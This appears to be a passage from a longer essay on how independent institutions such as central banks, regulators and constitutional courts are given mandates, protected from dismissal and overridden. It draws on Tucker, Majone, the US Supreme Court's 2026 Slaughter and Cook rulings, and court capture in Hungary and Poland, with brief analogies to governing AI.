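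5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power. Tax and social security are Tucker's examples of what to leave with politicians.
6. The legislature's committees can oversee how the agency does its job and, separately, whether the policy itself is working. Bank supervision often falls short here, because supervisors keep the condition of each bank secret and legislators learn of mistakes only after a bank has failed.
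7. Society can reward officials with esteem for keeping to the goal. A central banker who values the respect of other economists has a reason to refuse a popular but inflationary rate cut.

Together, the requirements for stable preferences and for a commitment problem leave only a fairly small set of policies, those that most people want in the long run and are tempted to abandon in the short run. There is no settled policy to protect if people disagree about the goal, and no need to protect one from politicians who can be relied on to pursue it. Low inflation fits well, but a choice of permanent values for AI might not, because people have yet to agree on the goal.

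Tucker's five design precepts deal with how to set up an agency that has met the criteria.

| Precept | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Purposes and powers | Legislators set an objective that outsiders can monitor and the public can understand. If there are several objectives, legislators rank them. The agency restricts individual freedom no more than its goal requires, and it may not create criminal laws or impose ruinous fines. |
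| Procedures | A committee decides by vote, with one vote for each member. Members serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician can fill the committee with allies. |
| Operating principles | The agency publishes the principles it will follow where it has discretion. |
| Transparency and accountability | The agency releases enough information for legislators to judge its performance and to debate whether the policy needs to change. |
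| Emergencies | Legislators decide in advance what happens when a disaster takes the agency to the limits of its powers. Only elected politicians may extend those powers. |

Tucker sets further rules for agencies with more than one mission. Each mission needs its own objective and its own committee, and most members of each committee should sit on no other. He worries that officials with two jobs would neglect the less visible one, and cites the Fed under Alan Greenspan as an example.

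The final principle, which no statute could fully enforce, is that officials with protected jobs should stay out of public controversies beyond their mandate. In his 2018 lecture, Tucker allowed central bankers to advise on government policies that monetary stability depends on, but not to offer opinions on other subjects they happen to know about. Self-restraint can also mean turning down power. In the Mercatus Center interview *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, he recalled that the Bank of England refused some of the powers the government offered it after the financial crisis. He admitted that this was partly self-interest, because officials feared that a bank with too much power would eventually lose it.

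Climate change shows that this rule can be hard to apply. Many central bankers treat it as part of their job because floods, droughts and new environmental laws can cause losses at banks. Van 't Klooster (2025) points out in *Central Banks* that the Fed stayed out of an international network of central banks working on climate risk during Trump's first presidency, then announced that it would join a few days after Joe Biden won the 2020 election. It left again in January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office. Congress had not changed the Fed's duties on climate in the meantime, so the timing makes it hard to believe that the Fed was only following its mandate.

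### Three American agencies

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz applied Tucker's criteria to three US financial agencies as they stood in May 2018. They stress that the verdicts are their own.

They found that the Federal Reserve's monetary policy came fairly close to meeting the criteria. Congress had given the Fed several goals without ranking them, but the Fed had explained publicly how it interpreted them, which gave outsiders something to monitor. Its work on financial stability fell further short. Congress had never said how much risk of a crisis was acceptable, although it could have set a limit on how often a severe crisis should be expected. Much of the relevant information was confidential information about individual banks, and some of the work took place in closed meetings with foreign regulators.

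The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had long held a broad mandate to keep markets fair, orderly and efficient, and it used the freedom this gave it. Congress made financial fraud a crime in 1934, but insider trading became criminal only decades later, through the SEC's own actions. Under Tucker's precepts, an independent agency could not frame criminal law in this way. The SEC was less insulated than the Fed, however, because Congress reviewed its budget every year and its chair customarily resigned when a new president took office. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz thought this weaker insulation was acceptable as long as the SEC mostly enforced the law. After the 2008 crisis, it also had to help keep the financial system stable, which is harder under political influence because politicians are tempted to let booms continue. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz suggested moving that task to a separate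 body, as Britain had done in 2012.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did worst in Cecchetti and Schoenholtz's assessment. Congress created it after the crisis to protect customers of financial firms and let it draw its budget from the Fed's income. But consumer protection was intensely political, the Bureau's policies and tools were still new, and Cecchetti and Schoenholtz could not tell what standard a legislator should use to assess its work. Tucker was similarly critical in The Regulatory Review, objecting that a single director held too much power under vague and conflicting objectives. He did not think the SEC should be fully independent either, because its job involves trading off competing values.

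None of the three agencies met every condition. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz still wanted to keep the Fed independent, because they found the commitment argument compelling, but they recommended tighter rules on emergency lending and asset purchases. They used the criteria to find what needed repair, which is sensible but doesn't settle how many conditions an agency can fail before it should lose its independence. People who like an agency's policies will probably tolerate more failures.

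### Choosing the instruments but not the goal

The usual way to limit a central bank's mandate is to let it decide how to reach a goal that others have chosen. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994) gave economists the standard terms. A central bank has goal independence if it can choose the final aims of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence if it can choose the means, such as the level of interest rates. New Zealand's central bank at the time had only instrument independence, because its governor had agreed on a precise inflation goal with the government. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither.

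Debelle and Fischer argued that central banks should have instrument independence without goal independence. In the economic models they reviewed, the definition of a loss is set for the bank, and nothing in the models justifies letting the bank set it. Across the 17 industrialised countries they compared, inflation tended to be lower where the law made monetary stability one of the central bank's goals and where the bank controlled its own instruments. The rules for appointing the bank's leaders made no significant difference. This is thin evidence for clear mandates, because a finer measure of how the law treated price stability alongside competing goals showed no significant relationship with inflation.

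Economists now widely accept the distinction. Mishkin (2018), a former Fed governor, said that in a democracy a central bank should be "goal dependent if possible". Mandates vary widely in how closely they follow this advice.

| Central bank | Goals in its legal mandate | Ranking of the goals | Who sets the inflation target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Price stability; support for the government's economic policy | Price stability comes first | The Treasury |
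| European Central Bank | Price stability; support for general economic policies in the EU | Price stability comes first | The bank's Governing Council |
| Federal Reserve | Maximum employment; stable prices; moderate long-term interest rates | None | The Fed's rate-setting committee |

The British arrangement is the closest to what Debelle and Fischer recommended. By law the Treasury must define price stability at least once every 12 months (HM Treasury 2025). The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, confirmed a target of 2 percent a year on the Consumer Prices Index (HM Treasury 2023). The target is symmetric, so inflation of 1 percent is as much a miss as 3 percent. The Bank of England cannot easily hide a failure to meet a number that somebody else sets. When inflation reached 3.3 percent in March 2026, the Bank had to explain the miss in a public letter (Bank of England 2026).

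The Fed's committee chose its own inflation target of 2 percent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026), the committee first adopted the statement in January 2012 and reaffirmed it in January 2026. The committee has also changed how it interprets the target. In 2020 it decided to aim for inflation somewhat above 2 percent after periods when inflation had been too low, and in 2025 it dropped that approach. Congress did not vote on either change, and it has never said what the Fed should do when lowering inflation would raise unemployment. Debelle and Fischer called the Fed's mandate vague and concluded that the Fed had considerable goal independence, whatever its officials might say.

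The European Central Bank has a clearer order of priorities but also defines price stability for itself. In 2021 its Governing Council changed its inflation target from "below, but close to, 2 percent" to 2 percent. Majone had explained in 1998 that elected politicians would struggle to agree on a precise target because European countries disagreed too much about inflation. That disagreement is a practical reason to let the bank choose, but it also suggests that the stable, widely shared preferences Tucker wants may not exist across the whole currency area.

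In an essay for the Cato Institute, Tucker compares three levels of precision for a central bank's mandate. A legislature could order the bank to keep prices stable and employment full over the medium to long term, a standard that leaves a lot to interpretation. It could require a stated rate of inflation, which is a rule for the objective. Or it could make the bank set interest rates by a formula. Tucker prefers a rule for the objective. A vague order hardly binds anyone. Most formulas depend on the equilibrium real interest rate, and he doubts that legislators could explain it to their voters, though they could explain why low inflation is good.

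A precise objective also changes how people argue inside the institution. Tucker told the Mercatus Center that the Bank of England's rate-setters never discussed what they were trying to achieve. When two of the nine members disagreed, it was about where the economy was heading, and a good argument could change a vote. Under a vague mandate, they might have been pursuing different goals without knowing it. A precise objective also limits politicians, because a president gains less from appointing a friendly chair who has to hit a fixed target. Tucker's contrasting example is again the SEC, which must protect investors, keep markets fair and help firms raise capital. The first Trump administration chose a chair who planned to put more emphasis on raising capital, which required no change to the law.

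Even a precise goal leaves important choices to the central bank. In 1991 Germany's Bundesbank knew that inflation was rising. Debelle and Fischer point out that it could have prevented some of the inflation by raising short-term interest rates to, say, 15 percent, but this would have caused a deeper loss of output. It chose to act gradually. This was formally a choice of instrument, but the bank was also deciding how many people would lose their jobs to bring inflation under control sooner. Debelle and Fischer did not think a bank isolated from political pressure should make that trade-off alone.

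Van 't Klooster breaks the process into four steps. A central bank turns the general words of its mandate into measurable objectives, picks a strategy and a set of tools, decides at regular meetings how far to use them, and trades in financial markets. The regular meetings best fit the familiar picture of technicians pursuing somebody else's goal. In the other steps, officials may be deciding what the goal means or which companies' bonds to buy.

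### The constitution as a mandate

The mandate of a constitutional court is the text of the constitution, and constitutions contain few numbers. Kelsen tried to explain how such a text could still limit the court by describing the judge as a negative legislator. Stone Sweet describes the counterpart, the positive legislator, as a member of parliament who may make law on any subject, within the constitution's rules on matters such as procedure and federalism. Kelsen admitted that striking down a statute is also a legislative act, but he thought it was limited because judges could only remove what conflicted with the text.

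This works best when the text is definite. It is usually clear whether parliament followed the required procedure. It is harder to say whether the German federation or the states have authority over triage, but judges can settle that without deciding who deserves an intensive-care bed. With rights to equality or dignity, however, a judge must first work out what they require. Kelsen regarded such rights as natural law, moral principles that each judge would have to discover. Enforcing them would erase the distinction, so he advised against giving constitutional courts any power over them.

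The countries that copied Kelsen's court ignored this advice, and Stone Sweet remarks that people now usually ignore it politely. By 2005, 85 of the 138 systems of constitutional review that could be clearly classified followed Kelsen's model. Most of the drafters of these constitutions had good reasons to go further than he did. West Germany's had just seen what a state without enforceable rights could do, and later drafters in southern and eastern Europe were also replacing dictatorships. They considered the protection of rights a precondition for democracy, and accepted that protecting them would sometimes lead judges to make law.

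A court that enforces broad rights would fail Tucker's criteria if they applied to it, because it has no clearly specified goal that outsiders can monitor and much of its work involves choices about society's values. Tucker wrote the criteria for agencies and treats constitutional courts separately, as guardians. But he objects when judges make major policy under ordinary statutes. US competition law is so vague that judges could move from the Harvard School, which distrusted markets dominated by a few large firms, to the Chicago School, which cares mostly about efficiency and prices. Companies faced quite different rules as a result, although no elected politician had chosen the change.

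### Who gained from the asset purchases

Central banks have tested the rule against big distributional choices more severely than any other agencies. After 2008 they cut short-term interest rates close to zero and still faced weak economies, so they created money to buy government bonds and other assets, a policy called quantitative easing. The purchases raise bond prices and so lower long-term interest rates, which encourages borrowing. They also tend to raise the prices of shares and houses. People who already own these assets gain first, and their gains are part of how the policy is supposed to work.

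Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that the Bank of England's purchases added an average of about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households and £350,000 to that of the richest tenth. The Bank economists who made the estimate also found that the gains were roughly proportional to households' existing wealth, so standard measures of inequality changed little. Whether the absolute or the proportional gains matter more is a question about fairness that a central bank's mandate does not resolve.

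The philosopher Peter Dietsch uses these effects to argue against Tucker's criterion. In *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019), he reasons that monetary policy now has significant distributive consequences, so if independent agencies may not make distributive choices, governments would have to take monetary policy back. Dietsch thinks this would be a mistake, since independence makes the central bank's promises credible, but he considers it just as bad to leave the consequences unchecked. He proposes looking for other institutional arrangements to manage the conflict. *Legitimacy Challenges to Central Banks* (Dietsch 2020) adds the unintended effects of monetary policy on the environment to those on income and wealth.

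Tucker can reply that his criterion forbids big choices about distribution, whereas Dietsch's argument starts from effects. Every policy affects distribution, including doing nothing. If a legislature orders 2 percent inflation and only one policy can achieve it, the legislature has implicitly accepted that policy's effects on rich and poor. Tucker asks for something close to this in his Cato Institute essay, where he says that major distributive effects should be built into the delegation, not left to the central bank's discretion.

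The reply is weaker when several policies would work. Suppose a central bank could bring inflation back to 2 percent either by buying bonds or by sending every household the same amount of money. Buying bonds would mainly benefit people with assets, while equal payments would matter most to people with little money. A central bank free to pick either would be making a large distributional choice, even if its reasons were technical. Central banks rarely consider such payments, partly because by convention they deal with banks and financial markets rather than citizens. Defenders of the convention can say that handing out money is a job for parliaments. If so, parliaments should make that decision explicitly, since it strongly affects who benefits when interest rates reach zero.

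Tucker's lecture also proposed that central banks keep their purchases as small and simple as their objective allows. If they buy private assets, they should buy across as many sectors as possible and select individual assets by formula, so that officials don't favour particular firms. Van 't Klooster replies that copying the market is not neutral either. Capital markets provide generous funding to industries with high carbon emissions, so a central bank that buys in proportion to the market gives those industries the same advantage. Someone also has to choose the formula, even if it prevents officials from favouring particular firms.

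Central bankers have offered a different defence, arguing that governments were not spending enough to prevent a recession after 2008 and that asset purchases were the only tool central banks had left. A deeper recession would have hurt many people who owned no assets, so a fair comparison has to include the jobs the purchases saved. Many central bankers also hold that monetary policy cannot change long-run output and only guides the economy back to its natural level. Van 't Klooster doubts that this makes monetary policy neutral. Officials are often unsure what that level is, and a recession they allow to go on too long can affect people's wages and employment for years.

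Majone's idea of judging an agency by its results requires people to know which results the agency caused. As in the argument about who was responsible for the recession, both central bankers and politicians have reasons to keep that unclear. Central bankers blame governments for leaving them with only one tool, while politicians blame central banks for what the tool did to house prices. The economist Milton Friedman read every annual report the Fed had published since 1913 and found that they described monetary policy as extremely powerful in good years, but as one tool among many, with limited power, in depressions.

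Few of the critics want to abolish independence. Van 't Klooster thinks that discretion is often desirable, and that some is unavoidable because a legislature can't foresee every choice and has many other things to do. He adds that private banks decide who gets credit, which seriously affects people's lives, and that reducing the central bank's role would not give voters those decisions. In *Central bank independence* (2015), Fischer argued that independence in monetary policy was still of the highest importance, though he and Debelle had warned two decades earlier that a central bank could have too much of it.

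People still dispute how to draw the line between a technical decision and a political one. Van 't Klooster thinks no definition will settle it and that legislatures should decide how much discretion to allow. Tucker similarly writes in The Regulatory Review that only politics can determine what counts as politics. Britain already involves an elected politician in decisions about asset purchases. In *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024), the Chancellor confirmed that the facility through which the Bank of England holds its purchased assets would stay in place for another financial year and for as long as necessary. Parliament could go further and require the Chancellor to state, before a new round of purchases begins, who is likely to gain and lose from it, while leaving interest rates to the Bank.

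## Appointment and protection from dismissal

A politician who dislikes how an independent body uses its mandate may be able to change that by replacing its members, without changing the mandate. Rules on appointment and dismissal make this slow and difficult, while still letting elected politicians renew the membership over time.

### Terms, votes and removal

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them by a simple majority, and a full term lasts 14 years. One term ends every two years, so a president who filled only expired terms would appoint two governors in four years and would not have appointed a majority until late in a second term. But governors often leave early, which gives presidents more seats to fill. Lisa Cook, for example, joined the Board in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, and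 the Senate later confirmed her for a full term ending in 2038. The governors share interest-rate decisions with the heads of regional reserve banks, whom the president does not appoint.

The 16 justices of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve for 12 years, or until age 68 if that comes first, and cannot serve again. The Bundestag elects half of them and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, elects the other half, each by a two-thirds majority.

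Both systems try to stop one politician from choosing the members alone. The American version depends on the president and the Senate being rivals, because a president whose party controls the Senate needs no votes from the opposition. In Germany, a government with less than two-thirds of the seats must find candidates whom some of its opponents will accept. The two-thirds threshold can also cause deadlock. In July 2025 the Bundestag called off a vote on three candidates because many Christian Democrats would not support a nominee of their coalition partner, the Social Democrats. The nominee withdrew, and the Bundestag did not fill the seats until September.

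The ban on second terms removes a judge's reason to please whoever controls reappointment. A Fed governor who has completed a full term cannot be reappointed either, but the president may renew the chair's four-year term in that role, so the chair has more reason than the other governors to please the president.

A long term gives little protection if a politician can end it early. The US president may dismiss a Fed governor only "for cause", a phrase the Federal Reserve Act does not define. In Germany, the federal president may dismiss a constitutional justice only if two-thirds of the court's own members authorise it.

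Staggered terms suit bodies that decide repeatedly, because later appointees can correct earlier decisions. They would do little good in a body that set a permanent AI commitment in a single decision, since the outcome would depend on who held the seats at the time.

### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

For 90 years, American law let Congress protect the heads of many regulatory agencies from dismissal, much as it protected Fed governors. The rule came from *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a commissioner without giving any of the reasons the statute required. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC was not purely executive because it filled in the details of laws somewhat like a legislature and judged cases somewhat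 like a court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that courts at first applied *Humphrey's Executor* broadly to multi-member agencies. Majone's account of American regulation rested on that decision. He argued in the 1990s that a regulator could be both independent and accountable, and his best examples were commissions whose members the president could not dismiss at will.

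In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute listed only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for dismissal. Trump accused them of none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which were bound to follow *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the commissioners' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

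Chief Justice John Roberts started with Article II of the Constitution, which vests the executive power in one president. He argued that a president must carry out the laws through subordinates, and has to be able to remove them to remain responsible for what they do. He found support in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a dismissed postmaster.

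The remaining question was whether the FTC exercises executive power. It enforces about 80 statutes, writes rules with the force of law, decides cases internally and sues companies, sometimes for billions of dollars. Roberts concluded that any agency that "executes" a law against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He thought the old labels "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" had only obscured this.

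Roberts also argued on democratic grounds that voters who dislike how an agency behaves should know whom to blame and whom to remove, and that an independent commission makes this harder. He added that agencies insulated from the president often just become more dependent on Congress. This is a serious objection to agencies whose protection reflects only a political bargain, a kind of protection Tucker also complained about. But it does not rebut the argument from credible commitment, which is that the problem comes from the politicians whom voters can remove. For example, a president who wants to win the next election may have good reason to go easy on a popular company.

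Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the 1935 precedent should have settled the case. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on it to build agencies, and companies and citizens had made plans expecting that agency decisions would not depend entirely on who was president. Because the Constitution does not address removal, she thought the matter was left to Congress and the president. She also warned that Roberts's reasoning might apply to civil servants, many of whom use some executive power.

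Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared part of her worry. Congress had given these agencies great power to make rules and judge disputes, apparently assuming that the president would not control them, but now the president does. Congress could try to take the powers back, but the president could veto the bill, so it may take two-thirds of both chambers to recover a power that a simple majority gave away. Gorsuch wanted the courts to enforce stricter limits on what Congress may delegate.

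After *Slaughter*, the heads of agencies like the FTC are much closer to agents than to trustees, in Majone's terms. They may still have to hold hearings, publish reasons and defend their rules in court, so the procedural part of his American evidence still holds. The reasoning in *Slaughter* would presumably also cover a new AI regulator with power to enforce rules against companies. The Supreme Court left open the status of some bodies, including the Tax Court and the Federal Reserve, though it addressed the Fed in its next opinion.

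### Why the Fed kept its protection

Cook's case began on 20 August 2025, when the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. It alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. Cook denies this. Less than half an hour after the letter appeared, Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!", and five days later he said he had dismissed her. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history.

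A district judge ordered that Cook could stay in office during her lawsuit, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court refused by five votes to four. Roberts again wrote the opinion, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter* made up the rest of the majority.

The government had argued that only the president could judge what counted as cause. If courts could review that judgment, it said, any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence should be enough to justify dismissal. It also argued that a court could not keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit, even if the dismissal later turned out to be illegal. Roberts rejected each argument because accepting it would have let the president dismiss governors at will, despite the for-cause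 protection.

He also rejected Cook's position that cause covered only ineligibility for the office or poor performance in it. The Supreme Court set what it called a substantial threshold but did not fully define it. Judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether it shows that the person is unfit for the post or the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise any past mistake could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

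The decision rested on narrower grounds. In 1901 the Court had said that an officer with a fixed term must have notice and a hearing before removal. Congress wrote the Federal Reserve Act 12 years later, and Roberts presumed it had that rule in mind. Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post provided none of these, so her dismissal was void.

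Roberts's reasons for treating the Fed differently from the FTC were mainly historical. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, and the Second, chartered in 1816, were largely free of presidential control. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the First Bank, thought even a suspicion of political control would ruin its credit. The Fed also sets its own budget, and privately owned regional banks take part in its decisions. Roberts concluded that the Fed continues a tradition of protecting monetary policy from political interference, and that appearing independent matters as well as being independent. In a footnote, he declined to say that Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

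The history is less reassuring than Roberts made it sound, because independent directors did not protect either bank from politicians who wanted to close it. The First Bank closed when its charter expired in 1811. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second in 1832, partly because he could not control the bank, and then easily won re-election.

Justice Clarence Thomas rejected the comparison between the Fed and the early banks. He argued that the early banks were corporations that provided banking services to the government and did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as lender of last resort. He said the Fed's founders had looked to Germany's Reichsbank instead. Thomas would have held the governors' protection from dismissal unconstitutional. He also argued that, even if the protection was valid, apparent mortgage fraud was sufficient cause for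 dismissal and the statute did not require notice or a hearing.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected that the majority had decided too much too early. The lawsuit was three weeks old when it reached the justices, and the record did not include the mortgage documents. He would have considered only the district judge's two grounds, both of which he thought were wrong: that cause excludes conduct before taking office, and that Cook had a constitutional right to a hearing.

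Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with much of this and pointed to the tension between the day's two rulings. The government had not challenged the constitutionality of the Fed's protection, yet the majority upheld it in a few paragraphs. Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, raised a similar objection from the opposite side. If the founders knew that some functions should be kept from political interference, she could not see why monetary policy should be the only such function.

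Kavanaugh answered that after *Slaughter*, people would immediately ask whether the president could dismiss several Fed governors at will, and he was unwilling to risk economic turmoil while the justices considered the question. This is a good reason to settle the question quickly, but it doesn't explain why the Constitution allows an exception for the Fed.

Only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined the majorities in both the FTC and Fed cases. The three justices who would protect the FTC also protected the Fed, Thomas would protect neither, and the other three did not say whether the Fed's protection is constitutional. The distinction between central banks and other agencies is now law, but few justices have argued for it.

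### A second attempt to dismiss Cook

The president still has considerable room to dismiss governors. The Supreme Court said that Trump could try again if he followed a proper procedure, which need not resemble a trial and may require only written submissions. The Court did not rule out conduct from before a governor took office as cause for dismissal, and it described judicial review of the president's decision as deferential. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) concluded that presidents can still fire governors if they establish cause more carefully than Trump did. Congress could also remove the protection, since it comes from an ordinary statute.

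The White House soon used that latitude. By early August it had demanded a response from Cook (ABC News, *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook*, 2026). In October Trump set up a committee to investigate the allegation and planned a hearing for early November (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). The White House calls it a "committee of inquiry", the same phrase Roberts had used for a panel that President William Howard Taft convened before dismissing two officials. Roberts cited that panel as an example of more procedure than the law demands.

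The panel's three members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom Trump chose to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, Trump's choice for labor secretary. Cook's lawyers called the panel "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). On 17 November they said she would not attend. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) adds that officials had threatened to go ahead without her and to hold her absence against her. The hearing is now due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). The panel will advise whether there is cause to dismiss her, and if Trump dismisses her, she can go back to court.

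The right to a hearing has so far kept Cook in office for more than a year, and the Fed raised interest rates in September against Trump's wishes while the second attempt to remove her was under way. But Trump also picked the panel that will judge her. If the courts defer heavily to its findings, the hearing will mostly have delayed the result. The other governors can also see that even an unsuccessful attempt takes time and legal fees to fight.

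Politicians can also put pressure on a central bank without dismissing anyone. The economist Carola Binder used country reports to record cases of political pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. On average, about a tenth of the banks were under pressure at any one time, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. The true figure is probably higher, because the reports will miss private phone calls. Binder also linked pressure to higher inflation. Banks with stronger legal independence were not clearly less likely to face pressure, which suggests that legal protection rarely deters politicians from trying, though a protected governor may find it easier to refuse.

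### How Hungary and Poland took over their courts

Hungary's constitutional court once had safeguards much like Germany's. Parliament elected the judges by a two-thirds majority, and a committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated candidates, so a government normally needed opposition support. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won 53 percent of the party-list vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, which allowed them to change the constitution on their own.

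In Hungary, the governing party, Fidesz, first changed the committee that nominates constitutional court judges, giving parties seats in proportion to their strength in parliament. After the court struck down a retroactive tax, Fidesz removed most tax and budget laws from its jurisdiction. It then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, filled the new seats and lengthened terms from nine years to 12. By 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of the judges. That year it also amended the new constitution to cancel the legal force of the court's earlier rulings and to stop judges from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

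Fidesz did not have to dismiss a single constitutional judge. It also avoided dismissing ordinary judges individually by lowering their retirement age from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior judges at once. Protection from individual dismissal does not help much against a general rule that removes the same people. The European Union's Court of Justice found the lower retirement age to be age discrimination in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the leading posts.

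In April 2026 Fidesz lost an election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won a two-thirds majority and with it the same power over the court that Fidesz had used. Removing the judges Fidesz chose may restore the court's independence, but it would also give the next large majority a precedent for doing the same.

When Poland's Law and Justice party won power in 2015, it lacked the majority needed to change the constitution, so it broke the existing rules. The outgoing parliament had just elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, three for seats that would open shortly before the new parliament first met and two for seats that would open afterwards. The tribunal later upheld the first three elections and rejected the other two. But President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the new government, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament elected five replacements, and Duda swore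 in most of them the night before the tribunal ruled. The government then refused to publish some of the tribunal's judgments, and by the end of 2016 the tribunal's president was a judge whom Law and Justice had chosen.

Law and Justice lost power in 2023, but the damage has been hard to repair. The new government stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings in 2024 because it considered the panel improperly composed. When parliament passed laws to reform the tribunal, Duda sent them to the tribunal for review. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, citing the irregular appointments of three judges and its president. Poland's government therefore has good legal grounds for ignoring the tribunal, but people who need a constitutional ruling still have no court that both sides accept.

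### What Germany put into its constitution

German politicians saw from these events that their own court was vulnerable. An ordinary statute set the number of justices and the length of their terms, and banned their re-election. So a simple majority in the Bundestag could have added a third Senate to the court and changed the election rules to fill it with allies.

In December 2024 Germany's main parties amended the Basic Law to protect the Federal Constitutional Court. The constitution now fixes the court's 16 justices and two Senates, the 12-year term, the age limit of 68 and the ban on a second term, and it confirms that other public bodies must follow the court's rulings. Changing any of this requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers. To guard against obstruction, the amendment also allows for a law that lets one chamber elect a successor if the other fails to do so in time.

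The requirement of a two-thirds vote to elect a justice stayed in the ordinary statute, so a simple majority could still abolish it. Putting it in the constitution would have prevented that, but any party with more than a third of the seats could then have blocked candidates indefinitely. This is a real risk, since the governing parties and the Greens together are seven seats short of two-thirds in the Bundestag elected in 2025.

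Even the stronger rules would not stop a party in Fidesz's position. Germany's two-thirds threshold protects the court mainly because no party has come near that share of seats in both chambers. The founder of an AI body could copy the threshold, but would also need several political groups of roughly comparable strength, which no appointment rule can create.

### Electing judges in Mexico

Mexico, by contrast, now lets voters choose its judges. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, whose reforms the courts had often blocked, secured the constitutional amendment for this in September 2024, shortly before leaving office. On 1 June 2025 Mexicans voted for all nine justices of a smaller Supreme Court, about half of the other federal judges and many state judges.

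Supporters of electing judges argued that the old judiciary was corrupt, full of judges' relatives and too friendly to the rich, and that judges with so much power should answer to the people. Considerable evidence supported the complaint about relatives. Elections also allow a judge who strikes down a popular law to say that voters chose her too. Central banks and most constitutional courts lack this kind of input legitimacy.

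About 13 percent of the electorate took part. More than a fifth of the votes for the Supreme Court were blank or invalid, and the leading candidate, Hugo Aguilar, received about 6 million votes from nearly 100 million eligible voters. The ballots were long and most of the names were unfamiliar, so many people carried printed lists of candidates to choose. All nine winning justices appeared on such lists. Observers from the Organization of American States advised other countries not to copy the system.

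Low turnout is only one problem with Mexico's judicial elections, and defenders can reply that it may rise as voters get used to them, and that even 6 million votes are more than an appointed judge ever gets. Lower judges may also stand for re-election after nine years, which gives them a reason to please a patron that judges serving Germany's single terms don't have. A new disciplinary tribunal, also elected, can dismiss judges without appeal. And voters could choose only among candidates screened by committees from the three branches of government, two of which were controlled by López Obrador's party, Morena.

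## Override, amendment and repeal

Waiting to replace a body's members is a slow way to change its decisions, so elected politicians may want to override a single decision instead. Majone thought that no democracy could rule this out, and that an override should be neither too easy nor too difficult. If a government can interfere easily, the body isn't independent, and delegating to it doesn't make the government's promises more believable. If interference is too difficult, the body may lose legitimacy, because its decisions can do serious harm outside its own field and no elected politician can stop them.

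Majone did not say how to strike a balance between making overrides too easy and too hard, but he also asked for them to be made openly. A government with a good case risks little by acting in public, while one doing a favour for a friend risks a great deal. A public override procedure can therefore be legally simple and still discourage misuse.

### Overriding a decision, repealing a power, undoing an effect

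In 1989 Germany's economics minister allowed the carmaker Daimler-Benz to take over the aerospace company MBB, although the Federal Cartel Office, the country's competition authority, had refused permission. The minister overrode only that decision, and the Cartel Office could still block later mergers. Parliament could have gone further and repealed the office's powers. But neither a new minister nor a new law would have separated the two companies. Once they had combined their factories and staff, splitting them up would have been a new and expensive undertaking.

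Being able to revoke a power therefore does not guarantee being able to reverse what has already been done with it. A central bank can cut interest rates that it raised by mistake, but the firms that failed in the meantime will not reopen. The Daimler case also shows that an override can be harder to reverse than the decision it replaces. If the minister had upheld the refusal, the companies could have applied again later.

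### From one minister to every member state

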